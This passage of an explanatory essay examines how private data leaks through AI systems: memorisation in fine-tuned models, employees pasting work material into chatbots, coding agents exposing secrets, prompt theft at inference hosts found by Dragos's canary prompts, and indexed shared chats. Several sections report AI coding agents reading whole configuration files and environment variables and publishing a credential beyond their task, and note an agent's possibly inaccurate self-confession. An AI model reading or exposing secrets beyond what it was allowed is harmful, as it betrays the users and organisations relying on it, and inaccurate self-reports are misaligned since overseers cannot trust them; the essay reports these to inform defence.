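The comparison with bestsellers does not hold for fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset for a particular job. A hospital might do this with past conversations between patients and staff. Such data may never have been public. The model is also trained on it last, and Wei and colleagues' experiments with planted passages suggest that models better retain material that appears late in training. *Pandora's White-Box* (2024) notes that companies increasingly fine-tune open models on sensitive internal data instead of training their own from scratch.

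SAFR AI's *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs* reports recovering more than half of the training set from fine-tuned models. But its methods need the model's weights, or at least the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, and ordinary chatbot users see neither. The result matters most for a company that publishes its fine-tuned model or gives users access to those scores.

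In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested whether someone could recover a particular person's details. They fine-tuned models on small sets of medical and legal conversations, to which they had added invented email addresses, cities and dates of birth. Because these details were invented, the models could not have learned them in their original training. The simulated attacker always knew the person's name. In some tests the attacker knew nothing else, and in others the attacker also had a few words about the person's symptoms or legal dispute. In the case most favourable to the attacker, the attacker had the whole record with the personal details blacked out.

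Even a little context substantially improved the attacker's success. This is a risk for organisations that share records after removing identifying details, because someone with a name and the matching redacted record might be able to fill in the gaps from the model. The attacker in this study could also see token probabilities. Some answers, such as a big city, are easy to guess, so Furukawa and Oprea also estimated how likely each answer was without the person's name.

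A developer's choices affect how much a fine-tuned model retains. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on reports of drug side effects, using a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Enlarging that set increased memorisation, but each increase in size had a smaller effect. A hospital that needs only a modest adaptation could therefore keep the set small, which would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

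In all this work the researchers built or chose the models themselves, so there was no outside victim to notice a leak. A real hospital would be better placed than most to check for one, because it has the training records and can test its model against them before release. Once others can download the model, they can extract data on their own computers without leaving an entry in the hospital's logs, so patients would depend entirely on the hospital having done that test.

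### How much does this matter for privacy?

Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, argues that it matters less than the headlines suggest. According to Stout (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Databases*, recent models complete only about 1–4% of test passages word for word, and they do so mainly with heavily repeated or formulaic text. Extraction usually takes contrived prompts, and confirming it takes access to the source. The people most exposed have a large online presence, such as academics and journalists, whereas a one-off detail about a private person is unlikely to come out. Much of what looks like leaked personal data is also a plausible guess, or comes from a web search or an uploaded file. (Whether a model legally contains personal data is a separate question.)

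Most of this fits the evidence on repetition, but Stout's extraction rate of about 0.1% for GPT-2 is only a minimum. Stout counts 604 confirmed cases in more than 600,000 outputs, of which Carlini and colleagues checked only 1,800. A third of the outputs they checked were memorised, but that rate is far too high for the whole set because they had picked the most suspicious ones.

The main reply to Stout is that a low average can hide a serious risk to particular people. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences are averages for particular models and procedures, while memorisation itself is uneven. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus contains the phone numbers of ten million people and that a model can reproduce one in 10,000 of them. The average risk is 0.01%, but it falls entirely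 on the 1,000 people whose numbers strangers can get out of the model.

Whether extraction is cheap depends on what the attacker wants. In 2023, spending $200 on ChatGPT produced details of dozens of people, at less than $10 a person. That is cheap for someone who will take anybody's details. But the method gave no control over whose details came out, so a stalker looking for one particular woman's address could have spent far more and got nothing. A search engine was probably the bigger threat to the woman, at least while her address was still online. If she had got it taken down, the model might have been one of the few places that still had it.

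Stout's case is strongest for ordinary people who appear occasionally on the public web, and weakest for patients or clients whose records went into a small fine-tuning set. Neither group can tell from published averages whether a model has memorised their details. The company that trained the model could test for a particular person's text, but it would need a reason to do so, and the person would first have to suspect that the text was there.

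## What do employees give to chatbots, and how good are the figures?

Private text can reach an AI company when an employee sends it to a chatbot for quick help with a task, without any training or extraction. A developer pastes in two hundred lines of source code to find out why a program crashes, and one of the lines holds a database password. A sales manager uploads a list of customers and asks for a cleaner spreadsheet. Someone in the legal department wants a forty-page contract cut down to one page.

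Many people who would never email a customer list to a stranger give company data to a chatbot without a second thought. A chat window looks more like a search box than a letter, and it names no recipient. The employee is also trying to get the employer's own work done. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026), from a company that sells data-tracking software, attributes the behaviour to a wish for faster answers rather than to malice. This fits an older pattern of employees mishandling data for convenience. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study of security incidents, convenience was a motive in 60% of the breaches in which insiders misused their access. Verizon gives the example of an employee who emails company data to a personal account to work from home.

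The chatbot account often belongs to the employee as well. On a company laptop, the employer may be able to see that the browser contacted ChatGPT, but it can't log in to a private account to read or delete the conversation, and the employee keeps the account after leaving the job. People can also use a company email address to open an ordinary consumer account, which has different terms for what the provider may do with the text. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) finds that 14.4% of the conversations employees hold under a company identity take place in such accounts.

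### Who does the measuring

Most of the figures come from companies that sell software to monitor or block what employees give to chatbots, and they cover only the customers who installed it. LayerX sells a browser extension that can see what employees paste and upload on websites. Its *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026) is the latest of several reports based on that data, and Akamai, an internet infrastructure company that recently bought LayerX, uses the same records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Personal LLM Accounts Drive Shadow AI Data Leak Risks* summarises figures from Netskope, another security company. Verizon pools data from almost a hundred contributors, some of which supply data loss prevention (DLP) software, which flags or blocks sensitive material before it leaves an organisation.

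The exception is a survey of 6,500 people in seven countries by the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, and CybSafe, a company that sells security-awareness software. ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools* gives the main results.

| Source | Who or what it covers | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verizon | Employees on company devices | 45% use AI at least once every 15 days, with or without approval; 67% of users do so through non-corporate accounts |
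| Verizon | 858,440 DLP events involving AI tools | Source code was the most common material; 3.2% involved research or technical documents |
| Netskope, in Infosecurity Magazine | People who use AI at work | 47% use personal accounts, down from 78% a year earlier; 3% commit all the recorded policy violations, an average of 223 a month per organisation |
| Cyberhaven | 222 companies with hundreds of thousands of employees | 39.7% of interactions with AI tools involve sensitive data |
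| LayerX | Conversations in its customers' browsers | More than 6% contain sensitive data |
| Akamai | LayerX's data | 47.11% of conversations take place under personal identities |
| The Alliance and CybSafe, in ASIS International | 6,500 people | 43% say they share sensitive work information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge |

A company usually buys monitoring because it has a lot to protect or already worries about its staff, so these customers are unlikely to be typical. I can't tell whether this makes the figures too high or too low. Worried companies may employ more people who handle secrets, which would raise the figures, but those people may also know about the monitoring and use their phones for anything risky, which would lower them. The seller also has a reason to lead with its most alarming figure. Still, the software records what people did, which a survey cannot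 do.

The survey reaches people who use their own phones, but it relies on them to admit to breaking a rule and to know which information is sensitive. It is also unclear whether the 43% refers to all respondents or only to the nearly two-thirds who use AI. If it refers to all respondents, about two-thirds of the AI users have shared sensitive information. If it refers only to the AI users, about 28% of all respondents have.

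### Several reports, one browser extension

Verizon's 45% and 67% also appear in LayerX's *Enterprise AI and SaaS Data Security Report 2025* (October 2025), but the two reports probably aren't independent. LayerX is on Verizon's list of contributors, and the figures for the year before match too. Verizon gives 15% regular users and 72% on non-corporate accounts, while LayerX's *Enterprise GenAI Security Report 2025* (February 2025) gives about 15% weekly users and 71.6% of access through non-corporate accounts. Verizon doesn't name its supplier for these numbers, but the most likely explanation is that LayerX's extension produced all of them.

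The match also casts doubt on the apparent tripling of AI use from 15% to 45%. In the 2026 data that Akamai presents, 18.24% of employees wrote prompts weekly, 30.47% monthly and 40.57% quarterly. The share who write prompts every 15 days should fall between the weekly and monthly figures, well below 45%. Perhaps many people open a chatbot without typing anything, or LayerX's customers changed. The 45% may also cover everyone who used AI over a longer period, in which case much of the rise would come from a change in how users were counted.

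Other writers then misreported the 45% as a measure of shadow AI. *Shadow AI triples in a year*, from the British IT services company Nasstar, says that 45% of employees use unapproved tools, and the trade publication Verdict makes the same mistake. Verizon's text includes authorised use in that figure. Its 67% measures only the kind of account, not whether the employer approved it, and an employer may have allowed some of those accounts or never made a rule.

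### The "77% of employees" headline

A more alarming claim, that 77% of employees share company secrets on ChatGPT, circulated in October 2025. *77% of Employees Share Company Secrets on ChatGPT, Report Warns* (Underhill, 2025) presented it as the finding of a new LayerX report. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, *Widespread Corporate Data Leaks via ChatGPT Use by Employees* (2025), likewise reports that 77% of employees paste sensitive company data.

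LayerX's report supports neither version. Its 77% is the share of people who paste anything into AI tools, even a paragraph from a public web page. LayerX calls these people "employees", but it also reports that 45% of employees use AI. Since only AI users can paste into AI tools, the 77% must be a share of AI users, as TechRadar's *Watch out* describes it, or about 35% of all employees (0.45 × 0.77).

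LayerX adds that 22% paste personal or payment-card data. If this means 22% of those who paste, it is just under 8% of all employees. If it means 22% of AI users, as in TechRadar's account, it is about 10%. The headline figure is roughly eight to ten times as high as these shares. In fairness to Underhill, personal and card data don't include source code or contracts, so the share of employees who paste some kind of company secret, which LayerX's October report doesn't measure, could well be above 10%.

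Underhill's article also says that about 18% of employees paste data into AI tools, which contradicts its headline. The 18% does not appear in the October report. It and several other numbers that Underhill credits to October come from the February report. The February report also has a 77% figure, but with a completely different meaning.

| Figure | LayerX report | What it is a share of |
| --- | --- | --- |
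| 45% use AI tools | LayerX, October 2025 | All employees |
| 77% paste something into AI tools | LayerX, October 2025 | AI users, on the only reading that fits the 45% |
| 22% paste personal or card data | LayerX, October 2025 | Probably the people who paste |
| 82% come from personal accounts | LayerX, October 2025 | Pastes into AI tools |
| 40% contain personal or card data | LayerX, October 2025 | Files uploaded to AI tools |
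| 18% paste something into AI tools | LayerX, February 2025 | All employees |
| About 50% contain company information | LayerX, February 2025 | Pastes into AI tools |
| 77% go to ChatGPT | LayerX, February 2025 | Visits to chatbots |

LayerX also confuses shares of people with shares of pastes, as journalists did. Its October report describes its 67% for personal accounts variously as a share of AI usage, of ChatGPT access and of employees. For messaging apps, it gives 62% both as the share of users who paste personal or card data and as the share of pastes that contain it. According to its summary, employees make 14 pastes a day through non-corporate accounts, at least 3 of them sensitive, but a later page gives 15 and 4. Akamai makes a similar mistake when it describes the 14.4% on consumer plans as a share of all workplace AI conversations. Its chart shows 14.4% of conversations under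 company identities, which would equal about 7.6% of all conversations.

### What counts as sensitive?

Cyberhaven's 39.7% and LayerX's 6% seem to describe the same thing, yet the first is more than six times the second. Netskope's figures imply an even lower rate. Its average organisation sends 18,000 prompts a month and records 223 violations, or about 1.2 per hundred prompts, if the two averages are comparable.

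The difference in units doesn't explain the gap. Cyberhaven counts interactions, such as a single prompt or paste, while LayerX counts conversations, which average about five prompts. A conversation has more chances to include something sensitive, so LayerX's figure should be the higher one.

Differences in definition probably explain much more. Cyberhaven counts whatever each customer has marked as sensitive, and leaves out only the customers who marked everything. If a company labels its whole sales folder as sensitive, a polite reminder to a client counts when someone pastes it from that folder. Netskope counts breaches of data policies, so a company with no rule about contracts will record no violations when employees share them. In the survey, each respondent decides what counts as sensitive.

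The sources also differ on what people paste. Source code came first by a large margin in Verizon's DLP data. In Cyberhaven's data, code made up 8.3% of the material going into AI tools, behind sales data (14.5%) and research (10.7%), while health records made up 1.9%. DLP software records an event only when it has a rule for that kind of data, and source code may be easier to recognise than a confidential plan in ordinary English.

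Trends within one company's data are somewhat safer than comparisons between companies. According to Netskope, the average number of AI users in an organisation tripled in a year, prompts rose sixfold and violations doubled. More sensitive material went out in total, but violations per prompt fell to about a third of their earlier level, so the doubling, though accurate, would be quite misleading if reported alone.

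The evidence shows that employees commonly paste work material into chatbots, that a large part of it goes through accounts the employer doesn't control, and that some of it is plainly confidential. It doesn't support a precise percentage for any of these. The figures also don't measure harm, because they don't cover what happens to the text after it leaves the browser.

### Samsung, New South Wales and CISA

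Named cases are much rarer than the percentages would suggest. The best known, at Samsung, dates from spring 2023. Soon after the company's semiconductor division allowed ChatGPT, engineers pasted source code into it and an employee submitted the contents of a meeting. Samsung noticed the leaks itself, and the Korean press made them public. Bloomberg reported in May that Samsung had banned such tools on company devices, partly because data on outside servers would be hard to retrieve.

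In October 2025 the government of the Australian state of New South Wales announced that a former contractor of its Reconstruction Authority had uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT in March. The file had more than 12,000 rows of information about applicants to a programme for flood-affected homes, including names, contact details and some health information. The government thought up to 3,000 people might be affected. Those people had no way to notice the upload themselves. The authority said it had no evidence the data had become public.

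The third case involved Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting head of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Politico reported on 27 January 2026 that he had uploaded contracting documents marked for official use only to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, blocked ChatGPT for most of its staff, but Gottumukkala had an exception. Automated warnings flagged the uploads, and officials reviewed the possible damage. The agency didn't announce any of this, and it became public because officials talked to a journalist. Akamai notes that the documents were not classified and that no attacker was involved.

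The three cases became known because an organisation noticed or disclosed the upload, or because insiders talked. The data did not publicly turn up elsewhere in any of them.

### Secrets that nobody pasted

A coding assistant is an agent that reads and changes a software project's files. It chooses many of those files itself, so it can send a password to the model's provider without the developer pasting anything. Programs often get passwords and access keys from configuration files or environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a program. An assistant that needs one harmless setting may read all the settings, including any passwords, and everything it reads can become part of the next prompt.

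*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026, TechRadar) describes an assistant that failed to find its configuration file during a routine code review and instead read all the computer's variables, including live passwords. It had read entire configuration files over ten sessions. Earlier warnings made no difference, but a warning reaches the model again only if the software around it saves and resends it. The story relies at least partly on the assistant's own confession, which is weak evidence because a model can write a plausible confession to something that never happened. A log of the files it opened would be much better evidence.

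Knostic, which sells security tools for AI, reports that Anthropic's assistant Claude Code automatically loaded files of secrets and that Anthropic's documentation did not mention this. One of Knostic's customers had a similar problem with another assistant, Cursor, which tried to upload an unrelated local file containing an access key.

Better numbers exist for a related leak, in which the secrets end up on a public website. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command. If the developer tells it not to ask again, it saves the approved command in a settings file in the project folder, often with any password the command contained. Some developers then publish the whole folder on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The security practitioner who writes the blog ironPeak did this and noticed only afterwards that the file held database passwords.

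The security company Apiiro found more than 104,000 copies of this file in public repositories (project folders with their full history). According to InternetUA's *Claude Code допоміг злити на GitHub 31 тисячу паролів і ключів* (2026), 1,122 of them, or about 1%, contained real secrets. With older versions and related files, the total was 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. Smith's *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (2026) reports the same totals. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) instead reports 1,122 secrets in the settings files and another 1,160 elsewhere. Those add up to only 2,282, so 1,122 is more likely the number of files, some of which hold several secrets.

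GitGuardian, a company that looks for exposed passwords, found far more: 31,088 secrets in 23,276 repositories. Of these, 5,343 still worked when found. In 263 repositories, the agent or an automated service built on it had added the secrets. InternetUA's account gives no figure for how many of the exposed passwords thieves used. The owner has to replace an exposed password, because deleting the file leaves the old version in the project's history.

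Apiiro compared 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code saved the full command this way by default. Anthropic's documentation advises developers to keep the file out of their shared code, but the software doesn't enforce this. Users reported the problem as early as August 2025, and many of the reports ended without a fix. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code's development, said the team was considering changes to how permissions work and a built-in scan for secrets.

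Images can leak by a similar route. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that agents posted images from more than 300 organisations, and that some of the images showed billing records. Anyone could have viewed these screenshots, but a company would not have known unless it searched for them or an outsider told it.

### Bans and approved accounts

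Samsung responded to its leaks with a ban. Nasstar argues that bans make the problem worse because staff move to private phones and accounts, but it offers no data for this and sells services around Microsoft Copilot, the alternative it recommends. It also cites a Microsoft-commissioned survey of more than 2,000 British employees, in which 71% had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. The survey shows that people want such tools, but doesn't separate employers that ban them from those that don't.

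Nasstar's argument is still plausible, and it would be hard to refute with the usual monitoring software, which runs on company computers. If a ban drove every employee to a private phone, the software would record no chatbot use, and the ban would appear to have worked.

The best evidence on approved accounts is Netskope's finding that the share of AI users using personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% in a year. Infosecurity Magazine takes this as a sign that company policies are starting to work. LayerX's data also suggest a decline in personal-account use, from 71.6% of access in early 2025 to 47.11% of conversations in 2026, though the two measures differ. The level of personal-account use is much less certain than its decline. Cyberhaven finds that 32.3% of ChatGPT use goes through personal accounts, while Akamai puts it above 60%.

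Violations in Netskope's data doubled over the same year, so the move to company accounts evidently did not stop people from sending sensitive material. The move may have caused some of the increase, because a company can count violations in accounts it manages but will miss many in private ones. An approved account mainly changes who can see the text and which contract covers it.

Settling the question would take a comparison of similar companies with and without a ban, and none of these sources makes one. Until one exists, an approved account, with personal ones blocked on company machines, looks like the better choice, mostly because it leaves a record the employer can check. That record may also show that the problem is smaller than a company-wide rule implies. If 3% of AI users commit all the recorded violations, as in Netskope's average organisation, a manager could start by talking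 to those users.

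## What happens to a prompt after it is sent?

An approved account gives the employer a contract with one company, but a prompt may pass through several. Suppose a lawyer pastes a settlement offer into the writing assistant of a note-taking app. If the app's maker has no model of its own, its software adds instructions to the text and sends everything to a host, a company that runs models on its own computers and charges other companies for access. The lawyer accepted the app's terms but has probably never heard of the host.

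In November 2026, the hosting company Fireworks AI disclosed its second security incident. The incident exposed customer data and some chats with the AI in the note-taking app Notion, according to *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

### The companies along the way

Between the app and the host there may be a router, a service that accepts requests in one format and forwards each to one of many hosts. OpenRouter advertises more than 600 models from more than 80 providers and can pick the cheapest or fastest for each request (Rašić, 2026, *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*). Developers don't have to deal with each provider separately, but they may not know which one received a particular prompt. A host can also forward requests, for instance to the laboratory that made the model. On some marketplaces, the seller is a reseller who passes the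 prompt to another company.

Ordinary encryption protects the text only while it travels from one company to the next. Each company decrypts it, so each can see the whole prompt and answer. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), from the news site anoni.net, makes this point, citing the security company Dragos.

The host's computers have to hold the prompt while the model answers it. They may then write a copy to a log, so that engineers can investigate errors or abuse. Employees may take samples to test new software, and a company that trains its own models may add the conversation to a later training set. A thief could take any of these copies without changing the answer the customer sees.

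Under zero data retention, a provider promises not to store a prompt after answering it. This reduces what a later intruder can find, but someone who already controls the server can copy prompts as they arrive. In a security incident report, the host NEAR AI (2026) said that on 8 November an intruder in one of its servers could have watched requests as they were processed, including those in the company's confidential mode. NEAR AI detected the intrusion itself and published its report the next day. It confirmed that the intruder had downloaded account details of about 100 users and retrieved chat history from some older agents, but it said only that the intruder could have seen live requests.

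### Retention and training terms

What a provider may do with a prompt depends heavily on the type of account. The table gives the main terms that three large providers had published by late 2025. The API is the connection through which other companies' software uses a model.

| Provider | Consumer accounts | Business accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | May train on chats unless the user opts out; normally erases deleted chats within 30 days | No training by default; normally keeps API prompts for up to 30 days to look for abuse; offers zero data retention to approved customers |
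| Anthropic | Trains on chats if the user's setting allows it, and may then keep them for up to five years; otherwise normally erases deleted chats within 30 days | No training by default |
| Google | May train on Gemini chats unless the user turns off the activity setting; may keep chats that reviewers have seen for up to three years | No training on Workspace customers' prompts without permission |

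Companies revise these terms fairly often, so anyone with something confidential to send should read the current version first. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic introduced the training choice and the five-year retention period for consumers. The consumer terms also apply when an employee opens a consumer account with a company email address.

Providers keep some chats past the usual retention period when their software flags a possible breach of the rules, and a court can override a deletion promise. In May 2025, a US court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted. The duty to preserve new chats ended that September. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise customers or API customers with zero data retention, so their contracts protected them in this case.

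People may also read the chats. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports from leaked OpenAI documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve the company's models. Cox's outlet, 404 Media, also saw real prompts, and the chats can include sensitive personal information. A provider's terms may allow this, but few users are likely to expect a stranger to read their question, and a patient named in someone else's prompt has not agreed to any terms.

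Outsiders normally have to trust that a provider follows its terms, because customers can't tell whether a prompt was stored or deleted. In 2026 Dragos found a way to detect at least some violations.

### The Dragos experiment

HD Moore, chief research officer at Dragos and creator of the well-known security-testing tool Metasploit, published *Three breaches, endless leaks* on 19 November (Moore, 2026). Between July and November, the team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt carried canaries, which are unique planted secrets whose later use proves that someone read the text. Some were web links that existed nowhere else, and others were working login keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The accounts those keys opened were empty and recorded everything a visitor did.

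Each prompt carried a different secret, so Dragos could trace each use of a secret back to the prompt, model, router and privacy setting involved, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. The team also mapped the routes requests took, partly by including the address of an image on its own server. Any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

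#### Three compromised hosts

Attackers were stealing data from three hosting providers, which Dragos has not named. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the companies knew they had been breached until Dragos told them. The prompts were bait, but the hosts processed them alongside real customers' requests, which Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied too.

The largest breach involved a couple of hundred AWS keys that Dragos had sent once each, to one provider, during a few short periods in late October. The attacker took every request that Dragos sent in those periods. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the attacker was copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems. KBY Technologies points out that this is an interpretation, not a confirmed cause. If Dragos is right, a retention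 setting could not have protected those requests, because the attacker copied them before the host decided what to store.

In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried the zero-data-retention flag. Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

The attackers tried some of the keys within hours. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that they searched the empty accounts for stored files and more secrets, and tried to create new users so they could return later. Their software sent tens of thousands of commands to AWS. Secrets from two of the hosts were found together on one rented server, so one attacker had probably compromised both. That attacker later added an AI-driven tool for testing computer defences, but used it only to confirm that the keys still worked.

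#### Resellers who kept the logs

One AI marketplace sends each request to the seller with the lowest price, and a seller who switches on request logging can read and keep whatever customers send. Dragos found sellers doing this who appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. They opened the planted links and tried the passwords by hand. One of them, on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed each login attempt. The same computer tested several of the AWS keys.

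Dragos had sent one of those keys only through a router, which was forwarding part of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The router's operator later told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped. A customer who deliberately avoided the marketplace could therefore still have had a prompt reach one of its sellers. Dragos does not name the marketplace or connect it with OpenRouter. It also found a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt.

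#### The laboratory that opened the links

One Chinese AI laboratory fetched the secret links from more than half of the planted prompts sent to its models between July and October. It did so for about two-thirds of the prompts marked for zero data retention or no data collection, so those settings evidently did not prevent it. Prompts sent to American hosts that resell the laboratory's models triggered the same automatic fetching.

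Someone using another cloud service also tried to download private code repositories named in the prompts, and this happened only with that laboratory's models. In another case, 24 days after Dragos sent a prompt, somebody posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have found the rest in stored data.

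Dragos did not name the laboratory in its post. On 26 November, Reuters reported that the laboratory was MiniMax, according to Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données, Apple retire Talkie* (2026). The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) also cites Reuters as reporting that Dragos had identified the company.

### The companies' replies

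MiniMax had already published a notice on 24 November. It said its security monitoring had extracted web links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them, including links from requests marked for zero data retention. It switched this off on the forwarding routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored links. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties, apart from the opened links.

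This explanation fits much of the evidence. A security system might open links to look for malicious pages. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) reports a delay of 40 to 130 hours for some of the test links, which a batch job could explain. Security monitoring might even explain the Feishu chat. Dragos inferred that the person who posted the link was reading a stored copy of the whole prompt, but a log of links would have been enough. Someone at the company could have looked up the eight characters that Dragos had supplied and sent the full link to colleagues. The attempts to download private code from another cloud are harder to explain as security monitoring.

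Even if the explanation is complete, it is not very comforting, because many people share documents through links that open for anyone who has the address. A list of "only links" can therefore give access to the documents themselves. By deleting the stored links, MiniMax protected customers from future theft but also removed material that an outside investigator could have used to check the company's explanation.

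On 22 November, three days after Dragos published, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints. An endpoint is one provider's access point for one model. Some of the endpoints belonged to providers that the researchers had flagged, and OpenRouter withdrew the status of the others as a precaution. It notified all potentially affected customers and began adapting Dragos's method for continuous testing. It also said that it would require assurances and validation before restoring an endpoint's status, and that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

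The three providers that OpenRouter removed may not be the three that Dragos found compromised. KBY Technologies notes that neither company has named its three or said that they are the same. OpenRouter could have removed a provider for breaking its data policy even if no one had broken into the provider's systems.

When a customer asks OpenRouter for zero data retention, OpenRouter sends the request only to endpoints it lists as eligible. The setting doesn't delete anything at the host, so how well it works depends on whether the list is accurate. A milder option excludes providers that may store data, but customers have to select it because the default allows those providers. Turning off training in the account settings excludes providers that train on prompts, but not those that only store them.

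Rašić describes the zero-data-retention flag as more of a wish than a rule, which fits MiniMax's case. Rašić also argues that there was no security breach, only providers that broke their promises, but this does not fit the three hosts. Dragos's evidence indicates that intruders were copying the data there, which could have happened even to a host that meant to keep its promise.

OpenRouter's announcement links to notices from three providers. Novita's notice concerns requests to MiniMax models, and Phala's is a preliminary incident report. Together AI, a large American host, told customers in *Security event* about an incident involving some of the prompts they had sent in June and July. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explains the cause. Together AI had collected samples of customers' prompts for software testing and kept them in a private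 online repository. An AI coding agent working on one of the company's public projects then published a credential that opened the repository, and an intruder downloaded the samples.

Those samples contained five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. Most of the requests dated from four days between 24 June and 14 July, which roughly fits the earliest of Dragos's three breaches, though that match is circumstantial. The samples came from prompts that customers had sent to get answers, and few customers would have expected a copy to be kept for software tests. The leak also combined two problems, since an agent exposed a password that nobody had pasted, and that password led to prompts that other people had sent.

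Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers who had used three of those models through its platform to treat every secret they had sent as exposed. It advised them to check old prompts and answers for passwords and private links, and to cancel any they found. Cancelling a password makes it useless to anyone who has it, but there is no equivalent fix for an exposed settlement offer or diagnosis.

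### What a used canary proves

When someone uses a secret that existed in only one prompt, a person or a program has read that prompt. Few other signs of a leak are this clear, since Dragos could identify the prompt and often the provider. The evidence is weaker when several companies handled the same request, because any of them could be the source. In the largest breach, each key had gone to one provider in one request, so the evidence there is stronger.

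The use of a canary login key is much stronger evidence of misuse than a visit to a canary link, which can have an innocent cause. Chat apps fetch pages to show a preview, security software scans them, and an AI service with a search tool may open links as part of its normal function. One large American provider was still visiting a secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service. The provider must have kept the link, but it is less clear that it did anything the customer would have objected to. Security scanners also sometimes check whether an exposed login key works, but they do not then search the account and try to add users.

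A used canary does not show that the reader kept the rest of the prompt, or what happened to the real prompts nearby. Dragos's statement that the attackers copied other customers' requests is an inference. It is a strong one for the largest breach, because a thief who copied every planted request during those periods had no evident way to tell them from real ones.

Unused canaries prove less than one might hope. Let *f* be the share of prompts that a thief copies and *u* the chance that the thief uses the secret in a copied prompt. If *n* prompts carry canaries, and each has the same independent chance, the probability of catching the thief is

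1 − (1 − *fu*)ⁿ.

If the thief copies one prompt in 1,000 and tries half the copied keys, 1,000 canaries would catch the thief only 39% of the time, while 10,000 would do so more than 99% of the time. This helps explain why Dragos sent so many. But if the thief wants business plans and ignores passwords, *u* is zero and planted keys won't catch the thief, however many are sent. The experiment therefore gives a minimum number of leaking hosts, and it is best at finding thieves who want access to computers.

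Dragos's results do not give a rate for the industry. The significance of three compromised hosts depends on how many services Dragos tested, and those services received different numbers of prompts. The two million figure counts test prompts, not leaked prompts or affected customers.

The results also provide little evidence about the risk to someone who uses ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini directly. Dragos reported thefts and secret forwarding involving hosts, routers and resellers, which the maker's own service can avoid. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, Dragos calls direct use of a first-tier provider the smallest exposure available, but warns that data-sharing agreements or a breach could still let prompts out. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, also reports no theft at such a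 provider. This is mildly reassuring, but it would be more so with figures for how many canaries went to each large provider. For example, finding no theft after 300 prompts would not rule out a thief who uses the secrets in one prompt out of a hundred.

Customers can instead run an open model themselves. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks that for most teams, self-hosting makes sense only for the most sensitive work.

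### Chats that turned up in search engines

In 2025 prompts became public through a much simpler route, ChatGPT's share button, which let users create a web page of a conversation to send to a friend. Users could also tick a box that let search engines find the page. On 30 July *Fast Company* reported that Google's results included nearly 4,500 of these conversations. The pages did not carry the user's name, but some conversations contained personal details, sometimes enough to identify the user.

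Reporters found the pages with an ordinary search engine because the web addresses of all shared chats began the same way. OpenAI removed the option within about a day and asked search engines to drop the pages, but others had already copied them. 404 Media reported in August that one researcher had collected nearly 100,000 shared conversations, so the number in the first reports was far too low.

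Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had a similar problem on a larger scale. *Forbes* reported on 20 August 2025 that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. Grok's share button created a public page without a warning that search engines might list it. The conversations included medical questions and at least one password.

OpenAI's design is easier to defend because ChatGPT's users had ticked a box, while Grok's had not been offered one. Still, someone sharing a recipe with a friend may not read the small print under a button, and nothing on the screen changes when a search engine later indexes the page. Both companies could have searched for their own shared pages at any time. The figures count exposed conversations, including harmless ones and ones users wanted to publish, and nobody knows how many strangers read them.

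### A scientific discovery and an unanswerable suspicion

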